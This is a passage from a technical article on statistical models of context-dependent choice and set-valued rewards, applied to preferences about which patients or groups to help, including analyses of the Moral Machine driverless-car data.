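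$$\frac{1}{1 + 3 \times \tfrac{1}{4}} = \frac{4}{7} \approx 0.57.$$

This is better than the Luce model, which would give each of the four patients a quarter, but it overcorrects. Restoring one half would require a pair effect of $\ln(4/3)$, or about 0.29, for each old patient.

### Low-rank versions

A questionnaire with 20 recipient types may not produce enough answers to estimate 379 parameters well. The *low-rank CDM* reduces the number by giving each recipient two short lists of $r$ numbers. The target vector $t_i$ describes how recipient $i$ responds to others on the menu, and the context vector $c_j$ describes how recipient $j$ affects others. The parameters of the CDM are then their products:

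$$u_{ij} = c_j^{\top} t_i.$$

With 20 types and $r = 2$, the model has 80 numbers, of which at most 76 are free. The number is this small because the model assumes that a few dimensions account for all the effects. If one dimension tracked age, for example, old patients might have similar context vectors, and respondents' answers about one old patient would help predict the effect of another.

Seshadri and colleagues tested this version on 3,355 answers from people who saw three of 120 nature photographs at a time and picked the one least like the other two. A full CDM for 120 photographs has 14,279 parameters, more than four for each answer. The full model still predicted held-out answers better than the Luce model, and the low-rank versions predicted them better than the full model. For most photographs, the dot product of the photograph's target and context vectors was negative, which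 means a near-duplicate made the photograph less likely to be chosen.

The odd-one-out task favours the CDM because which option is odd always depends on the rest of the menu. The choice of which patient to help need not depend on the other options in this way. The paper's other tests used simulated choices and surveys of travel around San Francisco, so they do not show how large menu effects are when the options are beneficiaries.

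### Feature weights that depend on the menu's average

The CDM identifies recipients only by label, so it has no prediction for a type that is missing from the data. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, use features instead. A Luce model with features gives option $i$ the utility $\theta^{\top} x_i$, where $x_i$ lists the option's features and $\theta$ holds their weights. In Tomlinson and Benson's *linear context logit*, the weights depend on the menu:

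$$u_i(C) = (\theta + A\bar{x}_C)^{\top} x_i,$$

where $\bar{x}_C$ is the average feature list of the options on the menu. The entry of the matrix $A$ in row $p$ and column $q$ is the change in the weight of feature $p$ when the menu's average of feature $q$ rises by one. In their example, people choosing among expensive restaurants care more about the wine and less about quick service.

This form follows from assuming that each option on the menu contributes separately to the shift in weights, that these contributions are averaged instead of summed, and that each is a linear function of the option's features. Like the CDM, the model therefore excludes any extra effect from two particular options appearing together. It has $d^2 + d$ parameters for $d$ features, so the kidney study's three features would need 12, compared with 55 for a CDM of its eight profiles.

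A made-up example shows how the weights can reverse a preference. A patient's youth is +1 at age 30 and −1 at age 70, and urgency is +1 for someone who will die within a month and −1 for someone who can wait. Youth has a weight of 0.5, and urgency has a weight of 0.25 plus 1.5 times the menu's average urgency. When a young patient who can wait competes with an urgent old patient, the average urgency is zero. The young patient's utility is then 0.25 and the old patient's is −0.25, so the young patient is chosen with probability 0.62.

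Adding a second urgent old patient raises the menu's average urgency to one third. Urgency matters more when the menu's average urgency is higher, so its weight rises to 0.75. The young patient's utility becomes −0.25 and each old patient's becomes 0.25, which lowers the odds of choosing the young patient over the original old patient from 1.65 to 0.61.

On menus of two, the model is less flexible than it looks. If age $a$ is the only feature, the difference in utility between $i$ and $j$ is

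$$\theta(a_i - a_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}A(a_i^2 - a_j^2),$$

which is the difference between two fixed scores, each equal to $\theta a + \tfrac{1}{2}Aa^2$. The product rule then holds. The linear context logit with age alone therefore cannot reproduce a respondent for whom age counts for more when the difference in age is large. For that it needs at least two features, with one affecting the weight of the other by a different amount than the reverse.

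Tomlinson and Benson compared their model with a fixed-weight one on seven data sets about sushi, hotels, cars and the shapes of US congressional districts, and on 13 social networks. Menu-dependent weights improved the fit significantly in four of the seven data sets and in all 13 networks. For example, people offered more oily sushi showed a stronger dislike of oiliness, and users who saw hotels with high star ratings chose more expensive ones. Tomlinson and Benson describe these findings as correlational. Someone whose search returns luxurious hotels may already have wanted an expensive one.

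The results also depend on the features an analyst picks. The same 5,376 comparisons of district shapes showed a significant effect with six features but none with 27, when $A$ added 729 parameters. A better fit did not always bring much better predictions. For held-out hotel bookings, Tomlinson and Benson measured how far down each model's ranking the chosen hotel was, from 0 for the top to 1 for the bottom. The average was 0.386 for fixed weights, 0.380 for menu-dependent weights and 0.320 for a mixture of subpopulations with fixed weights, although menu-dependent weights fitted the full data better than that mixture.

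Tomlinson and Benson's second model, the *decomposed linear context logit*, mixes $d$ choice models, each with its own base weights and with context effects from just one feature. They point out that the mixture can mean either that each person combines several sets of weights, or that each person has one set and the population contains several types. The formula and the fit are the same in both cases. The difference would matter for choices among patients, because every respondent reacts to several features of the menu only under the first reading. None of their data sets concerns beneficiaries.

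### Neural networks that compare or summarise

Aid agencies often choose several households from a list to help. *Learning Context-Dependent Choice Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) covers both this case and single choices. A *choice function* takes a menu and returns one or more of its options. Their model scores each option given the menu, then picks either the highest-scoring option or every option that scores above a threshold. They propose two ways to compute the scores.

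First Evaluate Then Aggregate (FETA) compares an option with each of the others and averages the results:

$$U(i, C) = U_0(i) + \frac{1}{|C| - 1}\sum_{j \in C,\, j \neq i} U_1(i, j).$$

A neural network learns $U_0$ and $U_1$ from the options' features. The formula is close to the CDM's, except that it averages the effects over the other options. In an example from the paper, a scores 0.2 and b scores −0.1 when the third option is c. When d replaces c, a scores −0.2 and b scores 0, so b now scores higher than a.

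First Aggregate Then Evaluate (FATE) summarises the whole menu before scoring anything:

$$U(i, C) = U'\left(i,\ \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} \phi(j)\right).$$

The function $\phi$ turns each option into a vector, and $U'$ scores an option against the average of these vectors. For households on an aid list, FETA would compare a household with each of the others separately, while FATE would compare it with a summary of the list. FATE could therefore suit respondents who want to help whoever is far below the average.

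Pfannschmidt and colleagues prove that FETA cannot represent every choice function once there are seven or more options. Suppose respondents choose a from {a, b, c, x} and from {a, b, c, y}, but b from {a, b, x, y}. Adding a's utility advantage over b in the first two menus and subtracting its advantage in the third cancels the effects of x and y. The result implies that a would beat b if c counted twice and no other options were present. Now suppose respondents choose b from {a, b, c, x′} and from {a, b, c, y′}, but a from {a, b, x′, y′}. The same steps imply that b would beat a if c counted twice, which contradicts the first result. The CDM has the same limit because all six menus contain four options, and FETA's averaging differs from the CDM's summing only by a constant factor when the menu size is fixed.

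FATE has no such limit. The proof assigns each option the logarithm of a different prime number. Because a product of primes can be factored in only one way, the average of these logarithms identifies exactly which options are on the menu, and $U'$ can then return any choice. A model that can reproduce any pattern of answers can also fit the noise in them, and different choices of $\phi$ can give identical scores. Pfannschmidt and colleagues warn that too much flexibility can lead to poor predictions on new cases. Their motivating examples are consumer products and technical problems, such as packing a knapsack of limited capacity, rather than choices among people in need.

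### DeepHalo and the order of interaction

A neural network such as FATE may predict well without showing whether one rival changed an option's utility or several did so together. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, designed a network that limits how many other options can act together. It starts by converting each option's features $x_i$ into a list of numbers $z_i^0$. Each layer $l$ then takes two steps:

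$$\bar{Z}^l = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{k \in C} W^l z_k^{l-1}, \qquad z_i^l = z_i^{l-1} + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \bar{Z}_h^l\, \phi_h^l(z_i^0).$$

The first step averages the current descriptions of all the options into a menu summary with $H$ entries. The second step multiplies each entry by a function of option $i$'s original description and adds the result to that option's current description. After the last layer, the option's utility is a weighted sum of the numbers in $z_i$.

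The number of layers limits how many options can act together because the multiplying functions use only the original descriptions. After one layer, an option's description contains products of its own features with those of one other option. The second layer averages these products over the menu and multiplies them by the option's own features again, which brings in pairs of other options. Each further layer adds one more option to the largest set that can act together. Zhang and colleagues show that a single layer without features reduces to the CDM. They also give a version with squared terms, in which $L$ layers let up to $2^{L-1}$ other options act together.

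If each option is a recipient, one layer would let the old woman's presence change the girl's utility. Two layers would also allow a change that occurs only when the old woman and the man are both on the menu as separate options. An ethics board could therefore decide in advance that at most two other recipients may jointly affect a recipient's utility.

Applying the limit during fitting matters. Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary network on simulated data that contained only pair effects, then deleted the network's larger interactions. Its error (the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice) was 0.764, compared with 0.092 for a DeepHalo model limited to pair effects from the start. The ordinary network had spread simple effects over large interactions that partly cancelled one another. Reading the effect of a single recipient off an unrestricted network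 could therefore be quite misleading.

Another simulation used menus of 15 options drawn from a set of 20, with random choice probabilities on each menu. With about 200,000 parameters, the typical gap between predicted probabilities and observed shares fell from 0.043 with three layers to 0.020 with five, and changed little with more layers. Zhang and colleagues present this as evidence of what deeper networks can express, but the five-layer network had begun to fit sampling noise. Each menu had only 80 simulated answers, so even the true probabilities would differ from the observed shares by about 0.027, which is more than the network's 0.020.

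The tests on real choices used data held out from training. The table gives the same error measure as above, so lower is better. RUMnet is a neural network whose utilities do not depend on the menu, and TCNet is a neural network based on the transformer, the design also used in chatbots.

| Model | Does the menu change utilities? | Hotel chain | London travel | Expedia hotels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
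| Luce | No | 0.774 | 0.864 | 2.624 |
| RUMnet | No | | 0.683 | 2.578 |
| CDM | Yes | 0.756 | | |
| Decomposed linear context logit | Yes | | 0.698 | 2.560 |
| FATE network | Yes | | 0.677 | 2.552 |
| TCNet | Yes | | 0.649 | 2.534 |
| DeepHalo | Yes | 0.748 | 0.643 | 2.526 |

DeepHalo had the lowest error on all three data sets, but much of its improvement over the Luce model did not require context effects. In the London data, which cover 81,086 trips, the Luce model gave the chosen way of travelling a typical probability of 0.42. RUMnet raised this to 0.51 and DeepHalo to 0.53. RUMnet therefore achieved more than four fifths of DeepHalo's reduction in error without any context effect, by letting utility depend on features more flexibly. On Expedia, it achieved about half.

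There is also little sign in these data that interactions among more than two options matter. On the hotel chain's data, the CDM achieved about 70 per cent of DeepHalo's improvement, and the remaining difference was measured on 465 test bookings. For shopping trips around San Francisco, a DeepHalo model limited to pair effects fitted almost as well as one with no limit (1.5339 compared with 1.5331). Zhang and colleagues did not test DeepHalo on data about beneficiaries, so it is not known whether choices among patients or households are equally simple.

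### When an option helps more than one person

All these models treat an option as a single item, described by a label or a list of features, so using them for groups requires deciding how to describe a group. If every group has its own label, the number of parameters grows quickly. With 20 types of recipient, there are 230 possible groups of one or two members, and a CDM would have 52,669 parameters.

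Describing a group by how many members of each type it contains is more compact. But under this description, the linear context logit still treats a group's utility on any one menu as a sum over its members. Each member's contribution depends on the menu but not on who else is in the group.

The linear context logit can reproduce the choices of the respondent who switches from the girl to the old woman when the same man joins both groups. Adding him raises the menu's average number of men by one, and the preference reverses if this increases the weight of old women relative to girls by enough. A model that values the old woman and the man as a couple can produce the same two choices. An analyst using the linear context logit would attribute the switch to the presence of men on the menu, even if the respondent cared about keeping the couple together.

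## Rewards defined on whole groups

A respondent who sees the old woman and the man as a couple values a property of the group that doesn't depend on the other options. A *set function* can represent this because it assigns one number to each whole group. When an algorithm maximises that number, the set function serves as a *set-valued reward*.

### Adding interactions one size at a time

Any set function that gives the empty group a value of zero is a sum of weights, with one weight for each subset of the group:

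$$V(G) = \sum_{S \subseteq G,\ S \neq \emptyset} w(S).$$

The weight of a single recipient is that recipient's own value. The weight of a pair is what the two add or subtract by being together, and the weight of a triple is whatever its members and pairs leave unexplained. A set function is *k-additive* if no subset with more than $k$ members has a weight. A 1-additive function is the ordinary additive model, and a 2-additive function is

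$$V(G) = \sum_{b \in G} v_b + \sum_{\{b,c\} \subseteq G} w_{bc}.$$

With 20 recipient types, the additive model has 20 parameters. Adding one for each pair brings the total to 210, and adding one for each triple brings it to 1,350. With no limit on group size, there are 1,048,575.

A single pair weight can reverse a preference. Suppose the person who joins both sides in the opening example is a woman instead of a man. The values below are invented, and the pair weight for the girl and the woman is −0.6.

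| Group | Additive value | Value with the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Girl | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Old woman | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Girl and woman | 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.8 | 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Old woman and woman | 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 | 1.4 |

An additive reward must give the same gap of 0.4 in both questions. With the interaction, the girl alone is ahead by 0.4, but her group is behind by 0.2. In a Luce model, the probability of choosing the girl's side falls from 0.60 to 0.45.

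These two questions can't show which pair interacts. A weight of +0.6 on the pair of the old woman and the woman would make the groups worth 1.8 and 2.0, which is the same gap. A third question could separate the two explanations by offering the girl and the woman against the girl alone. The larger group would be worth 0.2 more if the girl and the woman interact, and 0.8 more if they don't.

### Keeping only the interactions that the answers require

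An analyst who sets $k$ in advance may include hundreds of useless pairs and still miss a triple that matters. *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the answers to determine which subsets have weights.

Gilbert and colleagues illustrate this with a ranking of all 16 subsets of four elements. Every single element ranks above the empty set and every pair ranks above every single element, but the first three elements together rank below the empty set. This would be odd for people in need but is easy to imagine for players in a team, one of the paper's suggested uses. A 2-additive model can't reproduce the ranking because it makes the value of a triple equal to the sum of its three pairs minus the sum of its three single members. That difference is positive here, since every pair ranks above every single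 element, so the triple would rank above the empty set. A full third-order model would have 14 weights, but they need only five, one for each element and one for the triple. The values printed in the paper (1, 2, 3, 4 and −10) don't quite reproduce the ranking, since they put the fourth element above the first two together. Values of 3, 5, 6, 7 and −21 do.

Their procedure turns each answer "A over B" into a strict inequality, $V(A) > V(B)$. It then finds the simplest models that satisfy every inequality, meaning those whose largest interaction is as small as possible. It breaks ties by choosing the models with the fewest weights, and then those whose subsets have the fewest members in total. It predicts that a respondent will prefer one group to another only if every one of these models gives that group the higher value under all weights that satisfy the inequalities. Otherwise it makes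 no prediction.

A model should often abstain from predicting even when there are no interactions between recipients. Suppose a respondent has ranked four recipients individually, and an additive model must predict whether they would choose the top and bottom recipients or the middle two. Values of 5, 3, 2 and 1 fit the ranking and favour the top and bottom by 6 to 5, but values of 5, 4, 3 and 1 fit it equally well and favour the middle two by 7 to 6. An ordinary fitting method would still pick one set of values and make a prediction.

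In simulations with eight elements and error-free ratings, Gilbert and colleagues found that, excluding ties, the predictions their method did make were almost always more than 85 per cent correct. They also tested it on film ratings from 50 IMDb users, describing each film by its genres.

| Method | Pairs with a prediction | Correct, as a share of predictions | Correct, as a share of pairs with different ratings |
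|---|---|---|---|
| Gilbert and colleagues | 60% | 76% | 83% |
| Linear regression | 100% | 55% | 90% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 55% | 92% |
| Nearest neighbours | 82% | 48% | 65% |

The third column counts any prediction about two films with tied ratings as an error. Linear regression made a prediction for every pair, so its scores of 55 and 90 per cent imply that roughly 39 per cent of the pairs were ties. Most of the advantage of abstaining therefore came from making fewer predictions about ties, and regression found the preferred film more often when the ratings differed. When the options are people, it is still useful to avoid predicting preferences that do not exist. But the regression and the support vector machine also included interactions, so the test does not show whether the film ratings required interactions.

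### When one answer is wrong

A procedure that requires a strict inequality for every answer cannot treat any answer as a mistake. Suppose a respondent values the girl at 1.0, the woman at 0.8 and the old woman at 0.6, with no interaction between them. She chooses the girl over the old woman, but clicks on the wrong group when the woman is added to both groups. Her two answers require $V(\text{girl}) > V(\text{old woman})$ and $V(\text{old woman, woman}) > V(\text{girl, woman})$. No additive model satisfies both, so the procedure has to add a pair weight. The fitted model then contains a *spurious context effect*, which is a context effect that no respondent has.

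The simplest models now differ on which pair interacts, so the procedure may also abstain on other predictions that it would have gotten right. With 20 types, including pairs as well as single recipients raises the number of possible weights from 20 to 210. If the respondent gives opposite answers to the same question on two occasions, no set function can satisfy both inequalities, however many interactions it has.

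Such mistakes are hard to avoid. If a respondent gives a wrong answer 5 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one wrong answer in 28 comparisons (the number in the kidney study) is 76 per cent. Not every mistake contradicts an additive model, but longer questionnaires make one that does more likely. Gilbert and colleagues leave errors in the answers to future work.

Other researchers have tried to make the questioning itself more robust. Adam and Destercke's *Possibilistic preference elicitation by minimax regret* (2021) presents a method that can detect a user's errors while keeping the guarantees of the strict approach. Herin, Perny and Sokolovska's *Noise-Tolerant Active Preference Learning for Multicriteria Choice Problems* (2024) presents a method that chooses questions one at a time and has a theoretical guarantee of tolerating noisy answers.

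### Making interactions pay for themselves

For answers that an analyst has already collected, Herin, Perny and Sokolovska (2023), in *Learning Preference Models with Sparse Interactions of Criteria*, replace the strict inequalities with a penalty. Leaving out their scaling constraint and their treatment of ties, the method minimises

$$\sum_i \varepsilon_i + \lambda \sum_{|S| \geq 2} |w(S)|$$

subject to

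$$V(A_i) - V(B_i) + \varepsilon_i \geq \delta, \qquad \varepsilon_i \geq 0,$$

where the respondent chose $A_i$ over $B_i$ in question $i$. The constant $\delta$ is the margin by which the chosen group should be ahead, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the amount by which the model falls short of it. The penalty $\lambda$ applies only to interactions, so the values of single recipients cost nothing.

Suppose the answers about the girl and the old woman alone keep the girl ahead by $\delta$, and the interviewer asks the question with the added woman ten times. Putting the old woman's group ahead by $\delta$ instead of behind by $\delta$ requires an interaction of size $2\delta$, which adds a penalty of $2\lambda\delta$. The interaction lowers the loss by $2\delta$ for each answer that favours the old woman's group and raises it by $2\delta$ for each answer that favours the girl's. It therefore enters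 the model only if answers for the old woman's group outnumber those for the girl's by more than $\lambda$. Three mistaken answers in ten would never produce an interaction, while seven answers in ten for the old woman's group would produce one if $\lambda$ were below 4.

The penalty filters out isolated mistakes, but it can't distinguish rare interactions from noise, and it won't filter out mistakes that respondents make consistently. The value of $\lambda$ also matters a good deal. Herin and colleagues set it to 1 in their simulations, and with that value a margin of two answers would be enough in this example.

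Those simulations used 500 comparisons from hidden models with few interactions. With 16 criteria, the sparse method got 6 per cent of new comparisons wrong, a 2-additive model 22 per cent, and a 3-additive model 49 per cent, which is hardly better than guessing. The test favours the sparse method because the hidden models were sparse. The noise was also mild, since Herin and colleagues added small random amounts to each option's total value. This mostly causes errors between options of nearly equal value, whereas a careless respondent can make a mistake on any question.

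The same framework covers options that help people to different degrees. Let $x_b$ run from 0 (no benefit to recipient $b$) to 1 (full benefit). The *Choquet integral* is

$$C(x) = \sum_{S} w(S) \min_{b \in S} x_b.$$

If every benefit is 0 or 1, the minimum is 1 exactly when the option helps every member of $S$, so the formula gives the same value as the set function. Modellers usually also require that helping an additional recipient never lowers the value. The girl-and-woman example meets this condition because the pair is worth 1.2, which is more than either member alone (1.0 and 0.8), but the team example does not meet it.

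Herin and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers benefits of (0.5, 0.5) to both (1, 0) and (0, 1). No weighted average can represent this preference, because the score for (0.5, 0.5) is always halfway between the other two. A Choquet integral with a weight of 0.3 on each person and 0.4 on their minimum gives 0.5 to the balanced option and 0.3 to each of the others. A bonus that depends on the worst-off member of a larger group needs a weight on the whole group. A 2-additive model allows weights only on groups of up to two people, and a 3-additive model only on groups of up to three.

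### Groups described by attributes

A questionnaire may describe a group by its size, its members' average age and how urgently they need help, instead of listing who is in it. *Generalised additive independence* (GAI) is the corresponding condition for attributes. The utility is a sum of terms, each of which depends on a few attributes together:

$$u(x) = \sum_{S \in \mathcal{F}} u_S(x_S).$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the list of attribute sets that each have their own term, and $x_S$ holds the values of the attributes in $S$. For example, if age matters more when need is urgent, age and urgency share a term, while size can have a separate one.

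The terms are not unique, because an analyst can add a constant to one and subtract it from another without changing any total. In *Learning GAI-Decomposable Utility Models for Multiattribute Decision Making*, Herin, Perny and Sokolovska (2024) make the terms unique by requiring each one to average zero over each of its attributes. They then learn a small number of terms from noisy ratings.

One of their simulations bears on whether such methods learn interactions that do not exist. They generated 140 noisy ratings at a time from hidden models with ten attributes, then counted how many of the learned terms had no basis in the hidden model. When the hidden model was additive, there were no false terms in any of 20 runs. The average share of false terms was about 1 per cent when the largest true interaction involved two attributes, 8 per cent with three, 20 per cent with four and 16 per cent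 with five. The additive result is encouraging, but all the ratings in a run came from one hidden model with the same small random error, which makes them much more consistent than the answers of a divided population.

Herin and colleagues found that including interactions helped with only some data sets of real ratings. For judgements about accepting or rejecting job candidates, the average error fell from 0.201 with an additive model to 0.047 with their method. For psychologists' overall evaluations of job candidates, linear regression had the lowest error, at 0.082 compared with 0.084. None of the data sets concerns people in need of help.

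### One curvature parameter in place of many interactions

Some departures from additivity have nothing to do with particular pairs. A respondent may simply feel that the tenth person saved adds less than the first. A simple model of this takes the additive total and bends it:

$$V(G) = \Big(\sum_{b \in G} v_b\Big)^{\gamma}, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1.$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$ and members worth 1 each, groups of one to four are worth 1, 1.41, 1.73 and 2. Writing this curve as a set function requires a weight of −0.59 for every pair, +0.49 for every triple, −0.44 for every group of four, and so on. For 20 recipients, there are 1,048,555 interaction weights, all of which follow from $\gamma$.

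An analyst who overlooked the curve could badly misjudge larger groups. A 2-additive model that fits groups of one and two perfectly would give three people a value of 3 − 3 × 0.59, or 1.24, less than for two people. It would give four people a value of about 0.49, less than for one person.

Curvature also helps with a puzzle from the helping experiments. An additive model fitted to Erlandsson's choices between women and men implied that practically nobody would choose 100 men over 100 women, although some people in a different study did. Suppose instead that a group's utility is $c \ln T$, where $T$ is its number of men plus $r$ times its number of women. The utility gaps from the same choices, 1.24 between six women and six men and −0.82 between four women and six men, give

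$$c \ln r = 1.24, \qquad c \ln\frac{4r}{6} = -0.82,$$

so $c \approx 5.1$ and $r \approx 1.28$. With 100 people on each side, the gap in utility is still 1.24, and the model predicts that 78 per cent will choose the women. The actual share was 82 per cent. This model has two parameters, the same number as the additive one. The comparison remains rough, but it suggests that the additive model failed on the way value grows with numbers and not on any interaction between patients. (Adding strengths instead of utilities, as in the earlier kidney example, is the case $c = 1$.)

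### Inequality and learned welfare functions

A second simple departure is dislike of inequality. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, infer it from a decision maker's past choices. A *social welfare function* turns the utilities of all the people affected by an option into one number. Pardeshi and colleagues use the *power mean*,

$$M_p(u) = \Big(\sum_i w_i u_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p},$$

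where $u_i$ is person $i$'s utility, the weights $w_i$ sum to 1, and $p$ sets the curvature. At $p = 1$ it is the weighted average, which corresponds to utilitarian welfare. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes a weighted product, known as Nash welfare, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity it becomes the utility of the worst-off person. *Optimal Voting* (2026) uses the same family to evaluate voting rules under different ideas of fairness.

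Pardeshi and colleagues compare an option that gives two people utilities of 3 and 0 with one that gives them 1 each. The first has higher utilitarian welfare, but the second is better for the worst-off person. With equal weights, the preference switches at $p = \ln 2 / \ln 3$, or about 0.63.

For any positive $p$, the ranking of options depends only on $\sum_i w_i u_i^{\,p}$, which is additive in the transformed utilities $u_i^{\,p}$. The earlier preference for (0.5, 0.5) over (1, 0) and (0, 1) therefore does not require an interaction between people. With $p = 0.5$ and equal weights, the sum of square roots is 1.41 for the balanced option and 1 for each of the others. An apparent interaction may come from measuring each person's benefit on the wrong scale.

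A direct penalty on inequality also reduces the number of parameters. Suppose an analyst subtracts $\lambda$ times the absolute difference in benefit between each pair of people. Since $|x_b - x_c| = x_b + x_c - 2\min(x_b, x_c)$, the result is a Choquet integral in which every pair has the same weight, $2\lambda$. For 20 people, the analyst needs one number instead of 190 separate pair weights.

With so few parameters, learning takes less data. Pardeshi and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed for accurate predictions grows only with the logarithm of the number of people affected if the weights are known, and slightly faster than the number of people if they are unknown. Their bound also allows for answers that flip at random with a known probability $\rho$, and it grows in proportion to $1/(1-2\rho)^2$. The bound is about 1.6 times larger when one answer in ten is flipped,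 and 25 times larger when four in ten are.

Predicting choices well is easier than estimating $p$ accurately. Pardeshi and colleagues simulated choices using the estimated utilities of 18 people involved in a food-donation service and a power mean with $p = -1.62$. The learned values of $p$ varied considerably. The researchers suggest that changing $p$ has little effect on the fit when $p$ is negative, the range where the worst-off count most. The method also assumes each person's utility is known. If an analyst's utilities were the squares of the correct ones, the same choices would imply half the true $p$, so the estimate of inequality aversion depends on having the right utility scale.

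Neither kind of curvature can produce the reversal with the girl and the old woman. Suppose a group's value depends only on its members' own values and rises with each of them. If the respondent prefers the girl alone, her own value is higher than the old woman's. When the same person joins both sides, the groups still differ only in the girl and the old woman, so the girl's group must have the higher value, whatever the curve. Curvature can weaken the preference, or explain why six men outweigh four women. But to explain a switch after the same person joins both sides, a model needs a term that depends on who is with whom, or on what the other option contains. It therefore makes sense to fit a curve to a data set about groups and check whether any such switches remain before fitting pair weights.

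## Interactions found in millions of driverless-car judgements

The Moral Machine website has collected thousands of answers to choices in which the same character is added to both groups. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, a driverless car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and the respondent clicks on the outcome they prefer. Each group has one to five members, drawn from 20 characters. Every dilemma has exactly two options, so the answers cannot show how a third would affect people's choices.

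### How the website composed its groups

Respondents saw dilemmas in sessions of 13. Twelve tested six characteristics, with two dilemmas each for species, sex, age, fitness, social status and number of characters. The other one was completely random. For every characteristic except number, the website drew pairs of contrasting characters and split each pair between the two sides. An age dilemma might combine the pair "girl and woman" with the pair "woman and old woman". The respondent would then choose between a girl with a woman and an old woman with a woman, which differs from a choice between the girl and the old woman only by the extra woman on each side. The website also randomised which group was in the car's path, whether one group was inside the car, and who was crossing legally.

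Because of this pairing, a species dilemma always has only humans on one side and only pets on the other, in equal numbers. Groups that mix humans and pets appear mainly in the random dilemmas and in the number dilemmas, where one side has the same characters as the other plus some extras.

For each characteristic, Awad and colleagues estimated how much more often respondents spared characters who had it, averaging over everything else in the dilemma. For example, respondents spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones. This average does not show whether the preference for sparing children weakens when certain other characters are present. The respondents were also self-selected, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive evidence of what societies prefer.

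### Early models with fixed weights

The first models of these data gave every feature of an option a fixed weight, so an option's utility was a weighted sum of its features. Noothigattu and colleagues fitted separate weights for each person and averaged them into a model of the whole public. A voting rule then picks the winner in each new dilemma. They proved that the choice of rule hardly matters in this model, because the option with the highest fitted utility is always among the winners if the rule treats all voters alike and all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. They used weighted sums as a simple illustration of their approach and say that more general models could replace them.

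*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) describes characters by abstract features. A female doctor counts as one unit of "female" and one of "doctor", and three people crossing on a red light count as three units of "red light". A group's utility is a weighted sum of these counts. Each respondent has their own weights, but the model assumes that people from the same country have similar ones, so it can make reasonable predictions for someone who has answered only a few questions. Kim and colleagues tested this by fitting the model to the first eight answers in a session and predicting the other five. Accuracy improved as they increased the number of respondents from 4 to 128.

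Neither model has a term for who is grouped with whom or who is on the other side. Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, compared neural networks with a model like Kim and colleagues' on simulated respondents. The networks did better when the simulated respondents did not follow the form that the model assumed, but this did not establish whether real respondents depart from that form.

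### What interactions add to accuracy

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, looked for such departures in 15,226,477 answers to dilemmas between two groups of pedestrians. They started with a Luce model that adds up one fixed utility per character. Their hybrid model also lowers a side's value if saving it requires the car to swerve, and again if its members are crossing illegally. They then added features in four rounds and compared the results with a neural network, which could combine the same information about a dilemma in any way. They trained each model on about 80 per cent of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest, so memorising particular dilemmas would not have helped.

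| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| Summed character values only | 71.9% |
| Hybrid of the two | 75.6% |
| Hybrid plus six contrasts between the sides, such as humans against animals | 76.0% |
| Plus further contrasts, such as doctors against other humans | 76.4% |
| Plus two-way conjunctions | 76.4% |
| Plus three-way conjunctions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
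| Look-up table of the share choosing each side in every dilemma | 80.4% |

A *conjunction* is a feature that applies only when several conditions all hold, such as when the choice is between humans and animals, the humans are in the car's path, and they are crossing illegally.

The rules about swerving and illegal crossing added 3.7 points to the accuracy of summed values. These rules depend on what the car must do and how the pedestrians are behaving, not on who else is present, so they are not context effects. Everything added afterwards contributed 1.2 points, or about 12 more correct predictions per thousand. The look-up table's score overstates what is possible because Agrawal and colleagues tested the table on the same answers they used to build it, so it is always right when a dilemma has only one recorded answer.

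A small gain in average accuracy can hide a large error about a particular group. In one dilemma, the car must kill either a girl crossing illegally in its path or an old woman crossing legally on the other side. Respondents chose to kill the girl in 34 per cent of 11,554 answers, but the hybrid model predicted 64 per cent and so got the majority choice wrong. Correcting this would raise overall accuracy by only 0.02 points, because the dilemma accounts for fewer than one answer in a thousand. Accuracy also doesn't change when a prediction improves from 55 to 90 per cent, since both predict the same majority.

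### Comparing the simple model with a network

To find missing features, Agrawal and colleagues looked for dilemmas where the simple model was badly wrong. Comparing its predictions with the recorded answers can mislead, because the largest differences may come from bad data. The largest was in a dilemma with a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive in the car's path, and a dog and three cats on the other side. In 99.4 per cent of 649 answers, the respondent chose to kill the humans. The hybrid model predicted 11.5 per cent and the neural network predicted 16.8 per cent.

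Agrawal and colleagues found 44 similar dilemmas, with the same kinds of people in the car's path, an equal number of pets on the other side, and no crossing signal. Between 11 and 26 per cent of the answers to these dilemmas were to kill the humans. The 649 answers therefore look like a data error rather than a finding about that particular group of people.

Chance cannot explain the error. If the true share were 17 per cent, 649 independent answers would rarely miss it by more than five points. The number of answers is also suspiciously high. The website's sampling rules allow about 540,000 different species dilemmas with four characters on each side, so each should have received about two answers on average. Repeated or automated answering is a plausible cause, although Agrawal and colleagues do not identify one.

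Their method, *scientific regret minimisation*, compares the simple model with the network's predictions instead of the recorded answers. Let $f(x)$ be the true share of people who would choose one side in dilemma $x$. The recorded value is $y = f(x) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2_\varepsilon$. Let $g(x)$ be the simple model's prediction and $\hat f(x)$ the network's. The average squared difference between the recorded answers and the simple model is

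$$E\big[(y-g)^2\big] = E\big[(f-g)^2\big] + \sigma^2_\varepsilon.$$

The first term on the right is the simple model's real error, which the analyst wants to find. Replacing the recorded answers with the network's predictions gives

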